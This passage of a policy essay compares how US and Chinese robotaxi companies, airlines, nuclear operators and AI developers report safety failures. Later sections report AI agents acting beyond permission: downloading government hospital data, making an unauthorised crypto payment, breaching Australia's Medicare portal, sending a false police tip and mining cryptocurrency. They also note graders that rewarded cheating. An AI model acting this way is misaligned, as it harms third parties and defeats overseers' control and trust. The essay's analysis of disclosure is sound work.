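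Drexel and Kelley contrast two rail accidents to illustrate the effects of censorship. After a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, the public reaction led state legislators to work on new safety rules. After high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, Chinese officials promised reforms but buried the wreckage. Drexel and Kelley call the result "disaster amnesia", in which people who hear little about accidents can't demand changes and stay optimistic about risky technology.

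On this account, crises get worse because a local official who reports bad news may damage his own career. Chinese authorities covered up the 2002 SARS outbreak for about four months. The government then spent $850 million on a public health system meant to prevent a repeat. Yet weeks passed between the first recorded COVID case in December 2019 and 20 January 2020, when China acknowledged that the virus could spread between people.

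China's government wants the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. The essay argues that a country trying to catch up usually accepts more risk than the country in the lead. It compares China's AI drive to the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's rushed industrialisation, in which an estimated 30 million people starved to death.

In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley said that China has a "loose safety culture" and essentially no protection for whistleblowers. Similar claims have since appeared in work from the think tank CNAS. CNAS (2024) described an "outsized likelihood" that AI catastrophes would originate in China, and CNAS (2025) referred to the country's "more dangerous AI safety culture".

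The argument can affect policy in ways Drexel and Kelley may not have wanted. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites their essay among works that present AI as an arms race with China, and criticizes the use of such parallels to justify dropping established safety thresholds in the United States. But Drexel and Kelley also wrote that the United States faces a high risk of damaging failures and should strengthen its own AI safety work.

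"Culture" is a slightly misleading name for what they describe, because censorship and promotion incentives are political arrangements that a government could change. Kelley told Webster that Americans were once as enthusiastic about technology as the Chinese are now, until hard lessons changed their minds. If so, Chinese opinion should shift when people do hear about an accident. Something like this happened after the Tongling crash, when Xiaomi's orders fell sharply.

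Wenzhou is also a weaker example than the essay suggests. Within weeks of the collision, the government cut train speeds and stopped approving new railway projects. In December 2011 it published an investigation, blaming badly designed signalling equipment and poor management. The high-speed network had no comparable crash in the next ten years. The national freeze after the Wuhan stoppage was a similar response, except that nobody has published the investigation.

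The point about catching up may apply better to companies than to countries. Hello and Cruise were both rushing to catch up with the leaders, and each was responsible for one of its country's worst autonomous-vehicle incidents.

### China's safety record in aviation

In an interview with Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that funds his research, the George Washington University political scientist Jeffrey Ding said China had achieved a remarkable safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power, often leading the world on the usual measures. The case against China would not lead us to expect that record. When the FAA was helping India improve its aviation safety, it pointed to China as a model.

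The figures support him. In August 2010, a Henan Airlines jet crashed at Yichun, in north-eastern China, and killed 44 people. Chinese airlines then carried passengers for more than 11 years and 100 million flight hours without a fatal crash, until a China Eastern jet crashed in March 2022 with 132 people on board. American passenger airlines went even longer, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person.

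A record of 100 million hours without a fatal crash would put the true rate below about 3 per 100 million hours, with 95% confidence, by the method used earlier for robotaxis. This somewhat overstates China's safety, because the period begins just after one crash and ends just before another. Still, the record is long enough to be some evidence of safety, and censorship is very unlikely to explain it, because a government can restrict discussion of an airliner crash but can't easily hide the loss of a plane and everyone on it.

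China's earlier air safety record was poor. A crash in 1992 killed 141 people, and another in 1994 killed 160. The same party governed the country and censored the press then. Neither authoritarian government nor national culture, which changes slowly, can explain why flying became so much safer within about 15 years. New aircraft, better training and stricter regulation are more plausible causes.

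Regulators in the two countries have also sometimes acted contrary to national stereotypes. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after one crashed in Ethiopia in the second such crash in five months. The FAA waited until 13 March, after most other countries had acted. Boeing later admitted that employees had misled the FAA about the flight-control software involved. China made the right decision, although it had less to lose by grounding an American aircraft, especially during a trade dispute.

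Other industries in the same countries did much worse at the same time. In August 2015, five years into the Chinese airlines' safe run, a chemical warehouse in Tianjin exploded and left 173 people dead or missing. In April 2010, a year into the American airlines' safe run, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. It is hard to explain both results in each country by a single national attitude to danger.

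### Two ways to make people report mistakes

A crash that a report could have prevented led American aviation to protect people who report errors. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. NASA's confidential reporting system began in 1976, with a promise of leniency for pilots who report promptly.

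China had the opposite difficulty, according to Ding, because people in its aviation industry feared punishment for reporting that something had gone wrong or that a colleague had broken a procedure. He told Schmidt Sciences that China got around this by punishing people more for not reporting, and so achieved equally rigorous reporting "through different means and a different set of norms". He based this on what he called initial interviews, so his account is promising but not established.

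A simple invented example shows when each approach works. Suppose a pilot makes a small mistake. If she reports it, she loses 1,000 yuan in pay. If she hides it and her airline finds out, she loses 10,000. Reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 10%. More generally, she should report when

*f* < *q* × *s*

where *f* is the penalty for a reported mistake, *q* is the chance of discovery and *s* is the penalty for hiding it. The American approach reduces *f* almost to zero. The approach Ding describes raises *s*.

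Raising *s* works well for a hard landing, because the aircraft's recorder captures it whether or not the pilot reports it. It works badly when a pilot misreads an instruction but corrects the error in time. Nobody else may ever know, so *q* is close to zero and even a severe penalty for silence has little effect.

Robotaxis record nearly everything, which should make it easier to punish failures to report effectively. Chinese city officials can receive data from the cars in real time and could discover many unreported events if they looked. In the United States, NHTSA also relies on fines and offers no general protection to a company that admits a mistake. In this respect, American robotaxi regulation is closer to Ding's picture of Chinese aviation than to American aviation. Protecting people who report errors seems to be a feature of US aviation regulation rather than a national habit.

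### Safe airlines and a missing report

Chinese aviation also shows that an industry can become very safe without becoming open. More than four years after the China Eastern crash, China's aviation regulator had not published a final report, although the international target is about a year, according to an Associated Press report in the San Mateo Daily Journal. The regulator cited national security when it refused a public request for information (AirlineGeeks' *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns*).

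The public learned more from the United States. The NTSB had helped read the flight recorder because the plane and engines were American. It released the data on 1 May 2026 in response to a US Freedom of Information Act request, according to Insurance Journal's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (2026). The data show that someone moved both engines' fuel switches to cutoff. The plane then dived and rolled while the control wheels moved back and forth.

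Jeff Guzzetti, a former American accident investigator, concluded that the dive was intentional and that two people had probably fought for control. John Cox, a safety consultant and retired airline pilot, agreed that the commands came from the cockpit but thought the evidence of a struggle was inconclusive (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash* (2026)). The cockpit voice recording might settle the matter, but China decides whether to release it.

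If a pilot did crash the plane deliberately, we can learn little from the crash about Chinese maintenance or training, but a public report could still help other airlines. After a Germanwings co-pilot flew an airliner into the French Alps in 2015, French investigators published their final report within a year and recommended changes to how airlines and doctors deal with pilots' mental health. Airlines elsewhere have had no comparable report on the Chinese crash.

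American just culture has flaws too, because it works much less well for a pilot who reports depression than for one who misreads an instruction. Cox pointed out that pilots are often reluctant to seek help for mental illness because they could be grounded for months, and the San Mateo Daily Journal adds that they aren't paid while grounded.

### The nuclear record is harder to check

China's government said in 2019 that none of the country's nuclear power plants had ever had an event rated level 2 or above on the international scale, on which Chernobyl was a 7. The United States has had several, including the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, a level 5. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel, an event rated level 3. The operator paid $28 million after prosecutors accused it of misleading the nuclear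 regulator about its inspections.

These figures deserve less weight than the aviation figures because each country rates its own events, and a corroded reactor lid is far easier to hide than a crashed airliner. China also started later and could learn from other countries' mistakes. Its first plant began producing power in 1991.

An episode at the Taishan nuclear plant in Guangdong shows the difference. In June 2021, CNN reported that Framatome, a French company that helped build and run the plant, had written to the US government about a build-up of radioactive gas in one reactor's cooling system. Chinese officials then said that about five fuel rods were damaged, that this was normal and that nothing had leaked outside. EDF, the plant's French part-owner, said it would have shut the reactor down in France. The Chinese operator shut it down at the end of July. Nobody was hurt, and the damage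 may have been as minor as officials said, but the public learned of it through a foreign company's letter and a leak to the press.

Ding's evidence therefore undermines the claim that Chinese organisations are generally careless with dangerous technology, but it does less to counter the claim that China hides its failures. When it comes to disclosure, Taishan and the China Eastern crash look very much like the Wuhan stoppage.

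### How much do companies differ under the same rules?

National culture doesn't explain most of the robotaxi record, because American companies have behaved very differently under the same federal reporting order. Waymo generally let the public read its accounts of crashes, Tesla withheld its accounts, and Cruise submitted a false report. Neither American culture nor American law can explain such wide differences.

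Management explains some of the differences, most obviously at Cruise, whose leaders were hostile to regulators. Commercial interest explains some of the rest. Waymo wants people to see its safety record, while Tesla makes dramatic claims about its technology that detailed accounts of minor crashes might undermine.

Chinese robotaxi companies look much more alike from outside. Baidu and Hello both stayed silent for months after their worst failures, and Pony.ai's claims about its own record are too vague to check. The companies may share a weak reporting culture, or they may all work under the same political limits, which would make it hard for even a well-run company to stand out.

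Xiaomi's release of data shows that the limits on disclosure are not absolute. But a Chinese company can probably defend its product much more easily than it can publish the cause of an incident that embarrasses officials, like the Wuhan stoppage. Chinese companies may also differ greatly in what they tell city officials, which outsiders can't see.

Some of the companies are also hard to assign to one country. Two former Baidu engineers founded Pony.ai in California in 2016, and for years it developed its cars in both the US and China. If engineers' habits come from where they trained and worked, some of the habits of Pony.ai's engineers come from California.

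### What does the same company do under another regulator?

The most useful evidence comes from companies that have operated under both US and Chinese rules, because their owners and technology stay largely the same while the rules differ.

Pony.ai's 2021 crash in Fremont, which led California to suspend its driverless testing permit, is the clearest case. The recall that followed in March 2022 was the first NHTSA had overseen for an automated driving system. Pony.ai reported in its filing that, in rare circumstances, a software check could falsely detect a positioning failure and shut down the driving system while the car was moving. That description was specific enough for a rival to check its own software for the same fault immediately.

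Two months later, the California DMV found another problem and revoked Pony.ai's permit to test with safety drivers because the company had not properly monitored those drivers' driving records. There was no crash or video. The failure became public because the agency checked the paperwork and announced what it found.

Baidu disclosed more in California too. The state required companies to report each time a test car's driving system disengaged, either because it failed or because the safety driver had to take over. For 2019, Baidu reported six disengagements in 108,300 miles (174,000 km), or one every 18,050 miles. Baidu does not publish this kind of figure for Wuhan. The figure was not a reliable measure of safety, since companies had some freedom to decide which events counted and could choose easy roads. WeRide also tested in California and had to file the same reports.

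In March 2025, within weeks of a Chinese notice restricting misleading names for driver assistance, Tesla dropped "FSD" from the Chinese name of its driver-assistance system and called it "intelligent assisted driving", but it kept the American name.

Tesla has also released crash data quickly in China when it had a reason to. In April 2021, a woman climbed onto a Tesla at the Shanghai motor show to protest that her car's brakes had failed. Tesla at first said it would not give in to unreasonable demands. State media criticised its attitude, and within three days of the protest it had apologised and released data from the moments before the car crashed. The data showed the car slowing from 118.5 to 48.5 km/h before impact, which suggested that the brakes had worked. The woman said the release violated her privacy. Like Xiaomi, Tesla published information that helped its own case, but it still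 disclosed much more than it usually tells Americans about a robotaxi crash.

In each case, the company's disclosures changed with its regulator or its public, while its nationality stayed the same. But the comparison has weaknesses. Pony.ai and Baidu had only small test fleets in California, so they had little to lose by admitting failures there. Companies may also send their best staff abroad, and they have more reason to please officials in a foreign market they want to enter. Required filings show that these companies can explain their failures clearly, not that they would do so voluntarily.

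Baidu's Apollo Go tests in Hong Kong and London could provide better evidence. Hong Kong shares much of its culture with the mainland but has its own transport regulator and traffic law, so a difference in Baidu's conduct there would suggest that the rules were the cause. But Hong Kong's press has become less free since 2020, so its contrast with the mainland is now weaker.

London differs from Wuhan in culture and law. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it a crime for a company to falsify or withhold safety information, and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. That comes close to writing Reason's reporting culture and just culture into law. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. If Apollo Go has a serious failure in London after that and explains it promptly, its silence over Wuhan will seem to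 have come much more from conditions in China than from Baidu's own habits.

### What is left for national culture?

Public opinion about AI differs between the two countries. Drexel and Kelley cite a 2022 Ipsos poll in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and prosperous than the population as a whole, which probably exaggerates the gap. Americans are also wary of driverless cars. In a 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring organisation, only 13% of drivers said they would trust a self-driving car to carry them, and 61% said they would be afraid.

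These attitudes can change too quickly to be deep features of a culture. In surveys by the consulting firm Deloitte, the share of Chinese consumers who thought fully self-driving cars would not be safe fell from 62% in 2017 to 26% in 2018. In the United States it fell from 74% to 47%. Americans were more worried in both years, but the change within each country was larger than the gap between the two countries in either year.

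It is also unclear how public opinion affects a company's behaviour. A trusting public may put less pressure on operators to prove that their cars are safe, as Drexel and Kelley fear, but operators have more reason to hide a crash when the public is frightened. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports while running driverless cars in a market where the public was among the most suspicious of them in the world.

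Studies of aviation workers bear more directly on safety culture. For *Culture in the Cockpit* (2000), Ashleigh Merritt surveyed about 9,400 male airline pilots in 19 countries. Their attitudes to hierarchy and individual independence followed national patterns, even though they all did the same highly standardised job. A co-pilot who defers too much may not tell the captain about a mistake. Merritt was testing a scale devised by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, on which China scores 80 for acceptance of hierarchy and the United States 40. One would therefore expect junior engineers to find it harder to challenge their managers at Baidu than at Waymo.

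But another of Hofstede's measures suggests the opposite. *The relationship between national culture and safety culture* (Noort et al., 2016) found weaker safety cultures among air traffic staff in European countries where people are less comfortable with uncertainty. China scores 30 for discomfort with uncertainty and the United States 46, so by this measure China should have the stronger safety culture. The study covered only Europe, though, and its findings may not apply to China. A researcher who can choose between such measures after seeing the record could explain almost any result.

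Companies can also manage national habits without replacing the national culture, as Korean Air did. The airline had a terrible safety record in the 1980s and 1990s, including a crash on Guam in 1997 that killed 228 people, and many commentators blamed Korean deference to authority. It brought in a manager from the American airline Delta, retrained its pilots and changed how it promoted them. In the 25 years after the Guam crash, it did not lose another passenger in an accident.

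National culture probably has some effect, most likely on whether junior staff speak up inside a company, but no public evidence about robotaxis measures that. The rules better explain the differences outsiders can see, if we count China's political control of information as well as its traffic law. Companies explain much of the rest, especially in the United States, where they have more freedom to be open or secretive.

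### How much does silence reveal?

How much anyone should conclude from Baidu's silence depends on whether it reflects the company or the environment it operates in.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a Chinese operator has a poor reporting culture. The alternative is that it has a good one but works under political limits on what it can publish. One evening its fleet fails, and it says nothing. Suppose a company with a poor culture would stay silent 90% of the time, and a good company under those limits 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the culture is poor becomes

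(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 56%

The company's silence raises the observer's suspicion by only six percentage points. If the company were free to speak, and a good company would stay silent only 20% of the time, the same silence would raise that suspicion to 82%.

| Invented situation | Poor culture stays silent | Good culture stays silent | Chance of poor culture after silence | Chance of poor culture after an explanation |
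|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political limits on speech | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| Free to speak | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Law forces nearly everyone to explain | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |

Under political limits, an explanation is much more informative than silence. It would cut an observer's suspicion that the company has a poor safety culture from 50% to 25%, because few companies with a poor culture would take the trouble to explain. Where the law forces every company to explain, neither an explanation nor silence reveals anything about the company's habits. Pony.ai's recall filing in California roughly fits this case.

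Repeated silence is weaker evidence than it seems. Five independent silences under the same limits would raise the 50% estimate to about 78%, but if one instruction from the authorities caused all five, the last four would add almost nothing.

The 70% is the least well-supported number in the example. Someone who thinks Baidu could easily have done what Xiaomi did might put it at 50%, which would raise the result to 64%. Someone who thinks the Wuhan authorities had told Baidu to wait for the official findings might put it close to 90%, in which case we could learn almost nothing about Baidu from its silence.

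## Does conduct on the road predict how AI developers report danger?

If Baidu's silence over Wuhan reveals little about Baidu, it should reveal even less about DeepSeek or Zhipu, two Chinese AI developers that run no taxis. People still make such inferences. Drexel and Kelley, for example, based their conclusions about Chinese AI partly on train crashes and epidemics. A robotaxi looks like a closer guide than a train because an AI system drives it.

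The conduct of autonomous vehicle companies can help predict how AI developers report danger only if something connects the two industries. The same managers or officials could be in charge of both. Otherwise, companies in both industries would need similar reasons to admit failures, and outsiders would need a similar chance of noticing hidden ones.

### Do the same officials oversee both?

In the United States, mostly different agencies oversee autonomous vehicles and AI models. NHTSA and the state vehicle agencies have no power over AI models. Under SB 53, California's main law on frontier AI, developers report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek penalties from large developers that fail to do so. The DMV's speed in barring Waymo from freeways is therefore very weak evidence of how California would treat OpenAI.

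In China, there is more overlap between the bodies that oversee vehicles and those that work on AI safety. MIIT, which approves vehicles, also oversees the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that tests the safety of AI models. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing research group Concordia AI, the vice-chairs of a new national working group on AI safety standards include an official from CAICT and one from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. That ministry also runs the traffic police.

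But a different body, the Cyberspace Administration of China, registers AI services for public use. Developers also don't need Wuhan's permission to release a model, so the city politics that shaped much of Apollo Go's record have no obvious counterpart in AI.

### Companies that build both

Alphabet owns both Waymo and Google, whose DeepMind laboratory builds the Gemini models. Waymo has its own chief executives, and its openness about safety was a poor guide to Google's. In March 2025, when Waymo was already publishing its crash rates and mileage, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, dangers and test results. Google published a short one about three weeks later. Google and other developers had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about how they manage severe risks, and in August 2025 a group of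 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking that promise.

Baidu is a better test, because Apollo Go is part of the company and Robin Li speaks for both businesses. Baidu used to keep its models closed but has since released the weights of some flagship models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Anyone who downloads the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can test the model without asking Baidu, but Apollo Go gives outsiders no comparable access.

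On the other hand, *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg column from December, named five Chinese developers that had recently taken new safety measures, and Baidu was not among them. The column may simply have left Baidu out, so this is only a hint that the company says as little about its models as about its cars.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, also founded the AI developer xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade and lowered it from fourth place to seventh. The index covers safety practices in general, not just disclosure, but the result is roughly what one might have guessed from Tesla's habit of withholding accounts of its crashes.

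Three companies are too few to show whether conduct on the road predicts conduct in AI. Even if the two were unrelated, the companies would rank in the same order of openness in both fields one time in six.

### Failures that only the developer can see

When a robotaxi stops on a ring road, its passenger and the drivers behind it know at once, and the police soon afterwards. If an AI model deceives its testers in a laboratory, perhaps only the developer's staff will know, and even they may not if nobody reads the right log.

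This weakens the pressure to report. By the rule given earlier for the pilot's mistake, the penalty for hiding a failure has to be larger when discovery is less likely. Suppose outsiders would discover half of the failures that a robotaxi operator hid, but only 2% of those that an AI developer hid. The developer would have the same reason to report only if its penalty were 25 times as large. But AI developers face smaller penalties. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, while NHTSA can fine a company about $139 million for a related series of reporting violations.

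AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, are making the contrast less sharp because they can leave traces on other people's systems. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt its deleted pages from the edit history, which served the same purpose as the bystanders' videos in Wuhan. A day after they published, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

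Outsiders can also examine some AI models far more closely than any robotaxi. Many leading Chinese models have open weights, so researchers can run thousands of tests on them without the developer's help. Nobody outside Baidu can test an Apollo Go car this way. Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors models from 15 developers worldwide for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. But tests of a released model can't show what it did during training, or what a company's unreleased models have done.

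AI developers, unlike taxi companies, also have an incentive to report some dangers, because a system card that describes a dangerous ability, such as finding security flaws, advertises how capable the model is. Waymo would not attract passengers by reporting that its car is dangerous. An account of an embarrassing incident is therefore better evidence of a reporting culture than a long list of alarming test results.

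### What American developers must report

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

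The law sets a high threshold. An incident counts if it falls into one of four groups:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
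- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Waymo has to report it to NHTSA if one of its cars scrapes a wall and does $1,200 of damage. SB 53 generally doesn't require a developer to report that its AI agent entered a government website without permission if nobody was hurt, though data breach laws might.

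The public will also see much less of these reports than of the federal crash file. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. In this respect, California's rules for AI are closer to China's rules for robotaxi trials than to NHTSA's.

SB 53 improves on road regulation in one way. It protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally. No comparable scheme exists specifically for robotaxi engineers.

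### What OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered

Most of what outsiders know about AI incidents in the United States comes from voluntary disclosures. After the wiki episode, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. OpenAI published six reports on 16 September 2026 and began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, as Fried and Sabin reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). By 16 October, its disclosure page listed 19 cases.

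According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), most of the 19 happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, on 26 June, a model under test made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it.

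OpenAI discovered the payment in September and published the case in mid-October, about 16 weeks after the payment happened. Between 60% and 86% of that time passed before OpenAI knew about the payment, depending on the day of discovery. OpenAI's problem was largely that nobody had noticed, whereas Cruise's was honesty, since its staff knew about the dragging. In Reason's terms, OpenAI lacked an informed culture. SB 53 does little about this because its 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly gets more time.

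In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A reporting deadline like the one NHTSA sets for serious crashes would have helped Australia only if OpenAI had found the breach promptly.

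Anthropic's disclosure followed a similar course. The company reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and called the impact minimal. In July, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did not mislead any detectives, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

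Both companies did well at publishing causes. OpenAI reported that an automated grader, a second model that scores the first one's work, had not consistently penalised the behaviour in the hospital data case. Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio argued that graders may have rewarded successful cheating in earlier training and so made it more likely. Another developer can check its own training for that weakness, much as Zoox could learn from Waymo's account of its backlog.

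OpenAI and Anthropic also restricted their operations. OpenAI blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. These steps slow research, but neither took a product off sale, so the two companies gave up less than Waymo did when it withdrew from freeways.

OpenAI deserves less credit for disclosing unprompted. It created its disclosure page after a cyberattack in July on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and Hugging Face's chief executive has wondered what would have happened if his company had not made the attack public. OpenAI introduced its new disclosure rules only after outsiders had found the wiki posts. Still, its later reports included cases that no outsider appears to have noticed. Waymo also came under pressure before it disclosed more detail after the San Francisco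 power cut.

### What Chinese developers publish

Only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety evaluation results with any release over the past year, according to Concordia AI's 2026 report on AI safety in China, quoted in Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis counted models instead of companies and found a much lower rate. Of 857 releases by nine Chinese developers, including Baidu, between 2021 and mid-September 2026, only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the model, and only nine had one at or before launch (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026).

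The two results are compatible. Nine developers made 857 releases, about 95 each, and many of these were probably small variants of another model. A company that published one good report on its main model and nothing on 94 variants would pass Concordia's test and score about 1% on SemiAnalysis's. The longer period also includes years when few developers anywhere published such reports. Without an American count made the same way, the 3.6% can't show how far China is behind the United States.

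Late publication may matter more than the low total. DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model in January 2025 but did not publish detailed safety results for it until September, with a paper in *Nature*.

Chinese developers' reporting of risks changed noticeably in November 2026. When it launched its Hy4 model on 4 November, Tencent (2026) promised to publish system cards within days. It then published an 81-page document with independent evaluations of frontier risks, the first from a major Chinese AI company, according to Thorbecke. DeepSeek had also asked an outside assessor to test whether people could lose control of its V4 Pro model. Moonshot made its newest model less capable of cyberattacks, and Zhipu reviewed its newest model's security before releasing the weights in stages. Moonshot's and Zhipu's decisions may make the models safer, but Tencent's card is better evidence about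 disclosure because outsiders can examine its results.

Chinese developers have been slower to publish frameworks that commit them to act on such results. At least 12 companies worldwide had frontier safety frameworks by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Zhipu had promised one at Seoul, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that none of the Chinese signatories had yet fulfilled the commitments and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has published a risk strategy with test results, which shows that Chinese law does not prevent such disclosure.

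No Chinese developer is known to maintain a public incident list like OpenAI's. The nearest equivalent is a brief passage in a long technical paper by researchers linked to Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how an agent in training used the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency without being instructed to. The company's own security systems detected the activity, and no leak or outside investigator appears to have forced the researchers to disclose it. The passage is a better example of voluntary candour than anything Baidu has published about Apollo Go.

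Disclosures required by financial law are another source of information about AI developers, as they are about robotaxi companies. Zhipu and MiniMax have published share-listing documents, which AI Safety in China described as a new way to see how major Chinese developers present safety. But a model's misbehavior in a test would rarely matter enough to investors to appear in these documents.

### What the Chinese government receives

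Chinese AI developers report more to officials than to the public. Since 2023, companies whose public generative AI services can influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes a system of mandatory registration and testing that officials revise constantly. The system began as a way to control online information and now covers companion chatbots and, increasingly, agents.

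The main technical standard requires a model to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions. Most of the risks it lists concern content, such as political speech, discrimination and breaches of copyright. A model could pass while having dangerous abilities that the questions don't test. Registration covers only services for the public, so a model that a company uses only internally may not have to be registered. California's SB 53 is stricter here because it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

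The authorities publish the names of registered services but not their individual test results. CAICT also runs safety tests but anonymises most of the results it publishes, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Readers can learn how the industry is doing but usually can't tell which companies have problems.

China also has rules for reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025. Most companies must report a serious incident, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data, to the provincial cyberspace authority within four hours and explain its causes within 30 days of dealing with it. The rules allow leniency for a company that took reasonable precautions and reported promptly, and harsher punishment for one that caused major harm by hiding an incident. They therefore combine the American and Chinese approaches to aviation reporting.

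| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | What the rule makes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's order (robotaxis) | Most crashes, including many that only damage property | 5 days if serious, otherwise monthly | A crash file, updated monthly |
| SB 53 (frontier AI) | Injuries and catastrophic harm in defined cases, and some deception by models | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours in an emergency | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
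| China's 2021 trial rules (robotaxis) | Deaths, serious injuries and wrecked vehicles | 24 hours | Nothing |
| China's cybersecurity rules (all networks) | Serious harm to networks, data or services | 4 hours for most companies | Nothing |

A false tip that a police website filtered out as spam would probably fall below the threshold for AI incidents in both countries. Most near misses probably would too, just as they fall below the threshold in NHTSA's order.

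### Which findings from the road recur?

AI developers also disclose incidents late, but anyone who used the road evidence to predict that this would happen mainly in China would have been wrong. Waymo explained its San Francisco stoppage in three days, while OpenAI and Anthropic, working in the same state, took months to disclose several of their incidents. Outsiders can see a failure on the road more easily than one at an AI developer, which seems to explain the difference better than anything about American companies does.

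In China, AI developers, like autonomous vehicle companies, report danger to the state but not to the public. California's AI law follows the same pattern, so the United States has much less of an advantage in public records for AI than it has for autonomous vehicles. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents. That channel could become another way to report incidents privately.

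Large differences between companies also appear among AI developers. Three developers failed the Future of Life Institute's July assessment: xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe. Anthropic, another US company, came first. Nationality alone therefore doesn't explain DeepSeek's failing grade.

Chinese AI developers differ from one another much more visibly than Chinese robotaxi companies do. Half of the developers in Concordia's sample published safety results and half did not, whereas Baidu and Hello both stayed silent. This suggests that the robotaxi companies' silence comes partly from the politics of public accidents, and not from a general reluctance among Chinese companies to publish about safety. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because a stalled fleet might embarrass government officials in a way that test results don't. A serious public incident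 involving a Chinese AI agent would be a closer comparison to Wuhan.

For now, a developer's own record is a better guide to how it will report danger than any taxi company's record. Tencent's next few system cards will be informative, particularly if one contains a result that makes the model look bad. Baidu's conduct in Wuhan is most relevant to predictions about Baidu, but what the company publishes about its models should still carry more weight.

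## How could each country check the other's safety claims?

Tencent's system cards and Waymo's crash statistics are useful to another government only if it can verify them. The United States and China have made the most progress on this with driverless cars, because they helped write an international standard for the evidence a manufacturer must produce.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

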